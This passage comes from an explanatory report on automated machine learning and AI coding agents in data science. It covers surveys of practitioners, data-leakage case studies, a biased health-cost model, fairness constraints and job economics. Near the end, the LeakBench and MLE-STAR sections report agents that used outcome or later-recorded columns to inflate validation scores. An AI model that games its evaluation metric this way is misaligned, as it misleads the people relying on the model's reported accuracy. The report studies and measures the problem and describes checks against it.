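Jungo and Hewer then tried the models on patients who were not in the training data. Google's model got 82% of the odd-numbered images right but only 34% of the even-numbered ones, an average of 58%. Microsoft's got 88% of the odd and 6% of the even, an average of 47%. Both models labelled most images of either kind as odd, yet their average certainty was 76% for Google's and 72% for Microsoft's.

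The likely cause is that the validation images came from the same patients as the training images, with about ten images per patient. A model could therefore score well by recognising a patient's tissue and recalling whether that patient's number was odd. (A later section covers this form of data leakage.) A second control supports this explanation. Jungo and Hewer put half of each patient's images in one group and half in the other, so that recognising the patient no longer helped, and both platforms scored about 45%.

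On the brain-tumour task, this flaw did little harm because the two kinds of tumour look different, but a doctor could not have known that from the score alone. On the hardest real task, predicting a genetic change from a tumour's appearance, Microsoft's platform reported 83.5%, less than six points above its score for odd and even numbers. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* recommends that future studies keep all the images from one patient in the same part of the data, which would remove the problem.

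A doctor can run this kind of control without writing code, but it is easy to get wrong. If the doctor gives each image its own random label, most patients will have images in both groups, as in the second control, and the platform will report about 50%. The doctor would then conclude that the platform's scores can be trusted. The fault appears only if all of a patient's images get the same meaningless label. The platforms asked users only to upload and label images, so nothing would have prompted a doctor to consider which images came from the same patient.

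## Interviews and surveys of people who use the tools

People at work, unlike participants in an experiment, can ignore an AutoML tool, use it for one step or check its answers against an older model. Four studies published between 2021 and 2023 asked about these habits. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed staff of a multinational IT company in May 2020. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) interviewed people at organisations from tiny consultancies to companies with more than 50,000 employees. *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed software engineers on machine-learning projects and interviewed five of them by email. *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) interviewed users in fields such as healthcare, finance and retail.

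### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Use of AutoML | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 217 people with data science experience, of whom 75 finished the survey | Not required | Company Slack channels on data science, personal contacts |
| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 17 analysts, 12 managers | 8 active users, 10 experimenting, 11 with no plans to use it | Earlier studies, acquaintances and their contacts |
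| Calefato and colleagues | 45 people, mostly machine-learning engineers | All had used it | Twitter, Reddit, LinkedIn, personal contacts |
| Sun and colleagues | 19 people, mostly engineers and researchers | All had used it | Word of mouth, company mailing lists, social media |

Hardly any participants in these studies were the non-specialists AutoML's makers had in mind. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland counted one participant without formal training in data science. Everyone in Sun and colleagues' study, including the marketing manager, had at least two years' experience with machine learning. Ten of the 19 used only their organisation's internal AutoML tools, and an organisation with its own tool probably has enough engineers.

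The finding that most users are already technical therefore partly reflects where the researchers looked, since a customer service manager is unlikely to read a Slack channel called "deeplearning". But the finding has some separate support. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022), a review of industrial use, cites a report on small and medium-sized firms that lists a lack of expertise, and of money to hire data scientists, among the obstacles to adopting AutoML. This suggests that firms still need experts to use the software, because if it could replace a data scientist, firms without one would have more reason to buy it.

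None of the four samples can be used to estimate how common AutoML is. Calefato and colleagues cite two very different figures from other sources. In one survey of machine-learning teams, 20% to 30% of respondents had never used AutoML, so most had. On OpenML, automated workflows made up less than 2% of uploads, but that count is from 2014, before Auto-sklearn existed. The figures also measure different things, since someone who tried a tool once counts as a user in the survey even if they built every later model by hand.

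### What they used it for

All 45 respondents in Calefato and colleagues' study used AutoML to train models, while 33 also used it to evaluate them and 20 to build features. Fifteen used it regularly and 23 on selected projects. Calefato and colleagues also cite a study of about 22,000 GitHub projects, which similarly found that developers used AutoML tools mostly for training and evaluation.

Many participants described AutoML results as a starting point. One engineer said commercial platforms were most useful for a quick proof of concept, which shows a customer how good a model could be and gives data scientists a baseline if the project goes ahead. A healthcare manager in Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's study runs the default model for a new client, presents the trends it finds, and uses the client's reaction to decide what to build. A university researcher told Sun and colleagues that she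 compared AutoML models with ones her team had trained.

Some of the evidence for using AutoML to prototype is hypothetical. A telecommunications manager told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that a quick prototype "would be super helpful" in talking to clients. The manager was one of the 11 participants who knew about AutoML but neither used it nor planned to.

Some people used the tools for finished products. A researcher at a social network told Sun and colleagues that new data automatically triggered retraining, and that a new model could go into use automatically if it passed a set threshold. The head of technology at a Kenyan health organisation used AutoML for its chatbots and was satisfied with about 80% accuracy.

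Another telecommunications manager, whose team did use AutoML, told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that analysts could make small predictions themselves. The manager said specialists with PhDs would do it better but were busy with bigger problems, so the choice was between the analysts' model and no model. This is the best argument in the interviews for letting non-specialists use the tools. However, a bad model can be worse than none, and analysts without training may not be able to tell whether theirs is.

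### What they still did by hand

Much of the time that automatic tuning could not save went into preparing data. An analyst at an education company told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that their team spent 40% to 50% of its time bringing data together. Another participant described a huge amount of code to prepare the data and a tiny amount for the model.

Only five of Calefato and colleagues' 45 respondents (11%) used AutoML for data preparation, but most respondents did not prepare data at all. Six cleaned data, seven labelled it and eight collected it, so between eight and 21 people did such work, depending on how far these groups overlap. If the five were among them, between 24% and 63% of the people who prepared data used AutoML for it. Some of the harshest comments were second-hand. One engineer who rarely prepared data reported that colleagues who did so called the tools' support "garbage".

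People also kept control over whether to accept a model. An engineer at an insurance company told Sun and colleagues that the team compares AutoML's credit scores with those of its established model and investigates large differences. This check will catch a badly broken model, but it may also make the team doubt a new model that is right where the old one was wrong. The phone company couldn't use it on its first model of departing customers, because it would have no earlier model. Other participants inspected learning curves, which show how the error changes during training, or calculated measures of success their platform did not report.

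None of the 45 engineers who responded to Calefato and colleagues said they used AutoML without a person involved. Twenty-two chose the methods and settings before a run, 12 approved the system's suggestions, and nine let it run but could step in. Full automation may still exist elsewhere, since the social-network researcher's automatic deployment comes close to it.

Several participants in Sun and colleagues' study wanted people to keep making the decisions in medicine. One reasoned that a tool cannot be held responsible for a mistake.

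### Expertise and the wish for full automation

Wang and colleagues asked respondents how much automation they would prefer at each of ten stages of a project, on a five-step scale from none to full. On average across the ten stages, 14% wanted full automation. The most popular choice, at 42%, was a system that makes suggestions while a person directs the work. Another 22% preferred a system that directs the work with a person still involved. Most respondents were doing the work by hand at the time, so they wanted much more automation than they had.

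Domain experts and non-technical staff generally wanted more automation than data scientists did. Calefato and colleagues go further and write that the desire for full automation "appears to be inversely proportional to AI/ML expertise". Their data can't establish this, because every respondent worked on machine learning and the published results do not compare preferences by years of experience. The survey by Wang and colleagues compares job roles, but people answered only for stages they had worked on, and some stages had no answers from some non-technical roles. A manager who had never built a model would not have been asked about model building, though they might want software to do it.

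The answers may also be explained by people wanting to hand over routine work and keep the decisions they understand. In Wang and colleagues' survey, domain experts wanted a lot of automation in most stages, but like everybody else they wanted people to do most of the requirements gathering, where domain experts' own knowledge matters. Engineers who run models in production were generally more cautious about automation than people in other roles, yet most of them wanted full automation of deployment, which is part of their own job. Calefato and colleagues heard much the same from an engineer who was tired of writing repetitive code to connect models to other software.

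The strongest warnings about non-specialists came from people whose own skills the tools might make less valuable. A retail manager who did not use AutoML told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that it should be for data scientists only, and compared building models without understanding them to giving a child a loaded gun. The platforms that appeared to predict whether a case number was odd or even show that the worry has some basis, but the manager was not reporting an actual incident.

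Wang and colleagues also asked how much explanation people would need from an automated system. Expert data scientists wanted the most, and "citizen data scientists" wanted the least of any role. The researchers suggest this is because citizen data scientists' projects are less often tied to important business results. If so, their answers may change once their projects matter more to the business. A tool designed around these preferences would give the least information to users who may need the most help noticing faults.

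### What a collection of opinions can establish

Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues (2024), in *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations*, collected claims about AutoML from 54 academic sources and 108 others, such as blog posts and white papers. They sorted these into 18 benefits and 25 limitations. The benefits include faster work, better models and easier access for novices. The limitations include poor transparency, little flexibility in complex cases and uneven coverage of a project's steps. They conclude that the tools add to human expertise instead of replacing it, and need skilled users.

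A review like this is useful for identifying possible benefits and problems. A company choosing a tool could use the 25 limitations as a checklist. But the totals don't measure how often a problem occurs or how serious it is, so finding 25 limitations and 18 benefits doesn't show that the limitations outweigh the benefits. Sources may also repeat one another. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2023 survey of software engineers, so the two studies' similar conclusions are not fully independent.

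Interviewees' statements about the tools can be inaccurate. One engineer told Sun and colleagues that his company had built its own AutoML platform because Google's and Amazon's did not support tabular data. But Calefato and colleagues list tables among the data types that both companies' tools accept, and Google had sold a product called AutoML Tables. The engineer may have meant that the existing support did not suit his company, but a reviewer who took his statement literally would report a limitation that did not exist.

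### Data workers and AI in 2026

Language models spread among data workers much faster than AutoML had. In the *2025 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2025) from dbt Labs, which sells software for preparing data, 80% of respondents used AI in their daily work, up from 30% a year earlier. In Practical Data Community's *2026 State of Data Engineering Survey* (2026), 82% of the 1,101 respondents used AI tools at least daily, but only 10% said their organisation had built AI into most of its workflows.

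These surveys mostly cover jobs related to the data scientist's. Data engineers, who build the systems that collect and deliver data, made up 38% of the Practical Data Community sample, and machine-learning engineers just over 1%. The respondents came through a newsletter community and LinkedIn, which probably favours people who follow new tools. *AI Is Here, But The Hard Parts Haven't Changed* (Reis, 2026) reports a smaller survey in March in which 193 of 194 data professionals used AI. Because nearly everyone used it, this figure is not a useful measure of how the profession divides.

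About 82% of the 1,101 respondents named writing code as one of the areas where AI helped most, while 13% named data modelling (deciding how to organise data into tables) and 11% named governance and quality checks. Respondents could choose only two areas, so the low figures don't mean that AI is useless for the rest. But dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026), based on 363 responses, shows a similar imbalance: 72% prioritised AI-assisted coding, and 24% prioritised AI for managing data pipelines, which includes testing and quality control. In the same survey, 71% worried about wrong or invented data reaching the people who rely on it.

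The larger survey also provides evidence on the claim that a shortage of specialists holds companies back. When asked for their organisation's biggest bottleneck, 11% of respondents chose talent and hiring, fewer than chose lack of direction from leaders (21%) or poor requirements and other problems earlier in the process (19%). The respondents already work in data teams, so the survey misses firms that have failed to hire anyone. For the firms it covers, however, software that builds models would not address the most common complaints.

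### Practitioners' own accounts

Some practitioners have handed nearly all their coding to agents. Linacre (2026), in *Data Science in the Age of AI*, writes that after more than a decade in the profession, much of it spent programming, "in the last year I've barely written a single line of code". Linacre's main project is Splink, a library for linking records. An agent spent an hour looking for ways to speed it up and made its Python part 25% faster by adding 15 lines of code. Another rebuilt Splink to run in a web browser after fewer than ten prompts, a job Linacre estimates would have taken at least a month by hand.

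According to Linacre, people can safely delegate larger tasks when the agent has a stronger feedback loop, meaning a way to test whether it is on the right track. Most of the examples have a very strong one. The faster code has to pass Splink's existing tests, and examples rewritten for a new version have to give the same answers as before. At first, the agent can check a model that predicts which customers will leave only by its validation score, and that score would improve if the agent used a column filled in after customers had left.

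One of Linacre's projects is closer to ordinary modelling. An agent took about 20 prompts to collect pairs of names and words that do or do not sound alike, divide them into training and test data, and learn rules for matching them. The work would otherwise have taken perhaps two weeks. Linacre still chose the question, suggested the kind of data and required the rules to be simple enough to run inside a database.

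Ma (2026), in *How to stay in control when doing EDA with coding agents*, reports that teammates cut a week and a half of analysis to half a day, and calls this a five- to tenfold gain. In working days the gain would be about fifteenfold, which suggests that such estimates are rough. Ma also warns that speed without control is "just chaos", and in *Agents amplify expertise and ignorance* (2026) writes that working with an agent made years of experience matter more. An example in *Eric's Data Science Newsletter* from October suggests why. While testing a model for drug-safety monitoring, Ma changed one prompt, and the model went from detecting none of 38 cases to detecting 30. A user who didn't think to change the prompt would have given up on the model.

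These are signed accounts by experts who chose which projects to describe. They are good evidence that an expert can work this way, but they have no comparison group, and most of the time savings they report are based on guesses about how long the work would have taken otherwise.

Usage logs avoid some of these problems because they record behaviour. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task needed more expertise. That fits the interviews, in which people stepped in where their judgement mattered. But the logs don't show whether scientists who sent no follow-up checked the answer elsewhere. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI.

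### The comparison with self-service business intelligence

Reis (2026), in *Are Data Teams Cooked?*, describes several vendors who claim that their agents will do away with data teams. An executive would ask a question in a chat window, and the agent would find the data and answer. Reis compares this with the promise of self-service business intelligence a decade earlier, when companies bought programs such as Tableau and Power BI so that managers could make their own charts without waiting for an analyst.

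According to Reis, two research firms tracked the use of these programs within companies for seven years and found that it stayed at around 25%. Data teams remained and got extra work, reconciling the numbers in competing charts that departments had built from different definitions. Reis expects agents to have the same problem. An agent would not know, for example, that an old revenue table counts European refunds twice, or that the product and finance departments define an "active account" differently.

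The comparison works well for problems of definition. If the phone company's marketing department counts customers who stop calling as lost and its finance department counts only cancelled contracts, two agents can give different answers that are both correct. The comparison is weaker as a forecast. A manager had to learn to use a charting program, which may be one reason so few did, but can ask an agent a question in ordinary language. An agent can also read documents and compare tables, so it might find the double-counted refunds if somebody had written them down. Reis acknowledges that agents are much more capable than the older programs and finds that they work well in a small company with clean data. An adoption rate of 25% also doesn't show how many analysts a company would have hired without the software.

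### Why preferences are weak evidence of what employers will do

Most of the people who answered these surveys do not decide how many data scientists a company employs. Wang and colleagues asked which level of automation people would prefer, but not how much accuracy or money they would give up to have it. An employer might agree that a model built with human supervision is better and still buy one built without it because it costs a tenth as much. The chatbots with 80% accuracy were good enough for the organisation that ran them.

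Employees also have an interest in the answer. Wang and colleagues note that full automation may threaten the jobs of the people they surveyed. One manager told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that there was still plenty of room for people to work alongside automation, but also that the manual part was "getting cut out as much as possible".

Preferences also change as the tools change. Most respondents in 2020 were judging a degree of automation they had never used. Some data scientists have since stopped writing code, though few would have said in 2020 that they wanted to.

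Expectations about hiring have similar limits as evidence. In the Practical Data Community survey, 42% of respondents expected their data team to grow in 2026 and 7% expected it to shrink. Reis, who ran the survey, cites this against the vendors. But the answers were collected in December 2025 and early January 2026, so they predate the agents that the vendors were selling in September. They also came largely from people who still had jobs in data teams. Respondents more often expected growth where AI was part of most workflows (50%) than where there was no meaningful adoption (32%). This could mean that AI creates work for data teams, or that growing companies have more money to spend on both AI and data teams.

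## Failures that tuning does not detect

The people interviewed about AutoML gave many warnings about badly understood models but described few failures. Documented failures better show what a skilled practitioner is there to catch. Only one of the real projects below, a trial on share prices, used a commercial AutoML tool. The others show types of error that a tuner would also have missed. These cases don't give a failure rate, because people write case reports when something has gone wrong and nobody counts the projects that went well.

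### Why a tuner selects a leak

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on admission, which patients will develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Its data table has one row for each of 10,000 past stays, including 500 with sepsis. One column records whether the patient received a certain antibiotic. Doctors gave it to 490 of the sepsis patients after diagnosing them, and to 95 of the other 9,500 patients for other reasons.

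A model that predicts sepsis whenever the antibiotic column is "yes" misses 2% of the sepsis patients and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so its balanced error rate is 1.5%. A model that uses only facts known on admission, such as age and temperature, might have a rate of 25%. But on the day of admission, nobody has received the antibiotic yet, so the first model predicts that no patient will develop sepsis. Its balanced error rate in use is therefore 50%, no better than guessing.

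The tuner selects the first model because it compares configurations only by their error on the validation rows. Those rows come from the same table, where the antibiotic column is already filled in, so the first model's error is 1.5% and the other's is 25%. A separate test set or nested cross-validation would also give about 1.5%, and more data would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

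*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting which patients would die in hospital, deliberately leaving in columns that hospitals fill in after admission, such as length of stay. One program started with no columns and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the validation score. In all ten runs on artificial data, it selected every leaking column. An AutoML program also selected leaking columns.

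Leaks did not always produce suspiciously good scores, so a user who expects a nearly perfect score from every leak would miss some. On real records of 430,731 admissions, leaks raised the ROC AUC by only 0.07, but they raised the AUPRC, which is more sensitive when deaths are rare, by 0.38.

### Leaks in real projects

*Can we trust AutoML to go on full autopilot?*, by Niemer, Chen and colleagues, describes a trial in which a chief data scientist and four students tested H2O Driverless AI, a commercial AutoML tool, on share prices. They gave it five years of monthly data on about a thousand American companies and used it to predict each share's return over the next twelve months. The tool reported a correlation of 96% between predicted and actual returns.

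The team became suspicious because they had first calculated some simple baselines. One used the previous month's value of the outcome, which already contains information from the future, yet its correlation was only 24%. They then split the data by time, as a specialist would, but the model's correlation was still 90%.

The team studied the output and found that the tool had automatically created features from earlier outcomes. A return measured from January to January shares eleven of its twelve months with one measured from February to February, so last month's outcome is almost enough to predict this month's. In live use, nobody would know last month's outcome for another eleven months. When the team turned off these features and tested on periods that did not overlap, the correlation fell to 4%.

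Niemer and colleagues report that this final model had an average error of 23%, while predicting a return of zero for every share gave 14.5%. They write that the model still beat their baselines, and it did beat another one on correlation, but it was probably of little use to an investor. The trial involved one tool and an unusually difficult dataset, but it shows that an AutoML tool can create a leak that was not in the table it received.

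Testing a model on later data does not always reveal leakage. In one medical case, researchers built a model to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year, and it scored very well on unseen data from the following year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, praised this procedure but identified a major flaw. It was later classified as an illegitimate feature, a column the model should not have had, such as a stand-in for the outcome. If a hospital fills in such a column the same way every year, the next year's data will contain the same leak.

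Whether a feature is a leak can also depend on what the model is for. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney-disease models, found many that used the same laboratory values that doctors use to define the disease. Such a model can automatically classify existing patients, but its high score does not show that it can predict the disease early. Tuning cannot determine which use the hospital intends.

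Leaks can enter through rows as well as columns. The brain-tumour platforms, for example, trained and validated models on images of the same patients. Software can easily prevent this once someone specifies which patient each image comes from.

#### How common leakage is in research

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. The latest count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, dated May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields.

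They also reran the code of four political science papers in which complex models had predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. All four contained leaks. In one, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in another, they used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

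In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call their count of affected papers a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample. Many cases probably do remain undiscovered. But their list includes only reviews that found errors, and the share of affected papers in those reviews ranges from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to all 17 in one on satellite images. The list therefore doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, let alone in AutoML projects.

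### One sepsis model in several hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model was a form of logistic regression, and no study of it describes it as a product of AutoML. Epic reported a ROC AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospital and found a ROC AUC of 0.63. Of the patients the model flagged, 12% had sepsis or went on to develop it, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

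This drop reflects a difference in evaluation methods as well as the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. One of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

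The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that looked only at predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model gave higher risk scores to only 53% of patients who got sepsis. It seems to have relied on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Unlike the antibiotic column in the invented example, this information was available when the model made its prediction, but by then the doctors no longer needed the warning.

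*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of location more clearly, using one clinical definition of sepsis for 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The ROC AUC of Epic's old model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 between systems. The second version did better, at 0.82 to 0.92, after each system had adjusted it to local records.

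Even then, the hospitals could not use the same alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its threshold at a risk score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients first. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

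A model's measured performance also depends on how its predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a ROC AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction during a stay counts separately. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager shown only the 0.86 would have little idea how often the alarm would interrupt nurses.

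### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can predict its outcome accurately and still fail because someone chose the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example. American health systems used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme of extra care for people with complex needs. The model predicted next year's medical costs as a stand-in for those needs. The study doesn't describe the model as an AutoML project.

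The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of risk scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, so they cost less. Leaving race out of the model's features did not prevent the problem.

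Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias because they had the patients' detailed medical records as well as the model's scores and the patients' costs. The scores and costs alone would have made the model look fair. They estimated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance of automatic enrolment would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on patients left out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

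| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model predicts cost best, and the health model predicts illness best. A tuner would not compare these models, because the user chooses the outcome to predict before the search begins. Tuning the cost model further would have improved its predictions of cost.

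Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, but this corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Reviewing individual cases is therefore a weak safeguard when the model predicts the wrong outcome. When the manufacturer tried predicting an index that combined health with cost instead, its measure of the bias fell by 84%.

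### What a fairness constraint can do

Many people would now ask an AutoML tool to search for a fair model directly. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer et al., 2023), whose authors include Feurer and Hutter from the Auto-sklearn project, describes two main ways to do this. The tool can minimise error while keeping a measure of unfairness below a limit, or it can return several models with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and let the user choose.

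One common measure is demographic parity, which requires the model to select the same proportion of each group. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the search becomes

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \text{error}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|P(R=1 \mid A=a) - P(R=1 \mid A=b)\right| \le 0.05.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a configuration, $R=1$ means the model selects a person, and $A$ is the person's group. Another measure, equalised odds, requires the model to make each type of error at the same rate in both groups.

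Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are labelled suitable in the data. A perfect model selects those 80 people. It satisfies equalised odds, since it makes no errors, but the selection rates differ by 20 points. To reduce the difference to five points, the model has to make at least 15 mistakes, for example by rejecting 15 suitable men. Software can find the most accurate model under either rule, but a person has to choose between equalised odds and a limit on the difference in selection rates.

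That choice depends partly on whether the labels are right. If "suitable" means rated well by past managers, and those managers underrated women, more than 30 women may in fact be suitable. Weerts and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of bias from the data alone. A person needs to know how the managers produced the ratings. Similarly, with cost as the outcome, the health-care model would have passed a test of whether its predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients.

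A model can also satisfy a constraint without helping anyone. It can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the better-off group, or meet a quota for interviews by inviting the least qualified women, who are unlikely to get the job. Constraints on error rates also don't determine whether a city should use its model to find benefit fraud or people who qualify for benefits but have not applied.

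Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, but that AutoML can still help people pursue it. They cite research in which ordinary algorithms tuned with a fairness constraint matched or outperformed algorithms designed for fairness. Faster searches also let people try several definitions of fairness and examine the results. However, users may trust a model labelled "fair" and check it less carefully.

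The available tools give such users little help, according to *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis by Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (2025) that appeared online in August 2026. (This is not the Narayanan of the leakage survey.) The thesis tests eight AutoML tools, including AutoGluon, H2O AutoML and DataRobot, on hiring data. Few showed warnings about bias, and most reported final measures without explaining what caused differences between groups. They also did little to help users find proxy variables, such as a postcode that reveals an applicant's ethnic group.

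Narayanan concludes that the tools leave too much work to people who aren't trained to do it. The evidence on the tools' features is direct, but the evidence on users is weaker because Narayanan simulated non-experts by working through each interface step by step. The study was also not designed to compare the tools with specialists, so it can't show that a data scientist would have built a fairer model.

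### Checks that software can run

Specialists make all these errors too. Researchers wrote the 648 papers with leaks, and the maker of the health-care model was a leader in an industry where predicting cost was standard practice. Arvind Narayanan has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects more, according to Princeton University. A fair comparison would give specialists and software the same raw data and count the errors of both, but none of these cases does that.

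Software has an advantage in preventing procedural errors. Of the 41 entries in the Princeton list, 25 mention at least one of three such errors: having no separate test set, preparing the training and test data together, or using both sets to select columns. A tool that always splits the data first can prevent all three, unless the user made them before uploading the table. Only nine entries mention illegitimate features or information from the future, which are harder for software to recognise. These counts reflect what reviewers looked for, so they don't show how common each error is.

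Several programs now check for procedural errors. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) checks the code in a data scientist's notebook for training rows that reappear in the test set, preparation steps that use test data, and repeated use of the same test set. It can also rewrite the faulty code. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes software that blocks certain steps that cause leakage, whether a person or a program wrote the code. Neither approach would reveal that doctors gave the antibiotic after the diagnosis, because the code would look the same if they had given it before.

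Machine-learning agents might do better because they can read column names and descriptions, but they also create leaks. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several programs written by agents, including AIDE. In a test described in *MLE-STAR* (2025), an agent built features from the outcome it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose, but test accuracy dropped sharply because the test data did not contain the outcome. The developers added a step that checks the agent's code for leakage and corrects it.

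The most direct test of agents is again LeakBench, in which Bao and colleagues asked agents to choose the columns for the hospital task under different instructions. The table shows how many of ten runs included a leak.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | GPT-6-astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the best score; no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
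| Predict on admission and use nothing recorded later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leaks | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Revise the model after a program reports its faults | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The newer agents followed the instruction reliably, but they didn't work out that a hospital would need the prediction early. In a separate chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak without being told. Zero leaks in ten runs is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. The full logs of the August runs are missing, so the September results are more reliable.

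One sentence about timing prevented the leak in the September runs. A data scientist would know to include it, but a manager who asks only for the most accurate model might not. A tool could close much of this gap by always asking when the user needs the prediction.

Bao and colleagues also built a checker that doesn't depend on a language model. It records when each column becomes available and rejects any that come too late. A column calculated from others counts as available only when all its sources are, and the checker rejects columns of unknown origin. It made no mistakes in 90 test cases. By contrast, a filter that looked for forbidden column names caught every leak at first, but none once the researchers renamed the columns.

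The checker depends on correct information about when each column becomes available. Bao and colleagues supplied this information for their own data, and independent clinical experts have not yet checked it. The checker would also accept a false statement about where a column came from. At the phone company, the checker could block the final-bill code only if someone had recorded that the billing department enters the code after the customer leaves.

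## Jobs, pay and the distribution of gains

How many data scientists a phone company will employ, and what it will pay them, depends on which tasks the software takes over and how many more models people want once each one costs less. The company will still need someone who knows when the billing department enters its code, but that need alone doesn't determine employment or pay.

### When cheaper models add or remove jobs

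Software that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. It also makes the remaining tasks more valuable, because an hour spent defining the problem or checking for data leakage now leads to a finished model sooner. People may also want more models as they become cheaper.

Employment, measured in hours $L$, is the number of models $Q$ times the hours of work per model $h$:

$$L = Q \times h.$$

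Suppose a consultancy's data scientists build 100 models a year and spend 100 hours on each. That takes 10,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs. New software then halves the time per model.

| Models clients want | Hours needed at 50 per model | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | −50% |
| 150 | 7,500 | −25% |
| 200 | 10,000 | none |
| 300 | 15,000 | +50% |

Employment falls if clients want fewer than 200 models and rises if they want more. If the software saves less time, less extra demand is needed to keep employment steady. For example, if it automated only tuning and saved 20 hours out of 100, as in the earlier illustration, employment would stay the same if clients wanted 125 models.

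Clients respond to the price of a model, however, and wages are only part of that price. If computing, data and managers' time make up half the cost, halving the data scientists' hours lowers the total by only a quarter. Let $s$ be the share of wages in the cost, $r$ the fraction of the hours that remains, and $\varepsilon$ the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices follow costs and the elasticity is constant, employment stays the same when

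$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln\left(1/(1-s+sr)\right)}.$$

The elasticity of demand needed to keep everybody employed is 1 when wages are the whole cost. It rises to 2.4 when wages are half the cost and the hours halve.

There seems to be no published estimate of this elasticity for prediction models. Google argued that only a handful of businesses could afford machine learning, which implies a lot of unmet demand. But few of the data workers surveyed in early 2026 named hiring as their main bottleneck, and a phone company makes a limited number of decisions where a prediction is worth paying for.

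### Pay depends on which tasks disappear

Automation can affect pay and employment differently. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018, with pay in constant dollars.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
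| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

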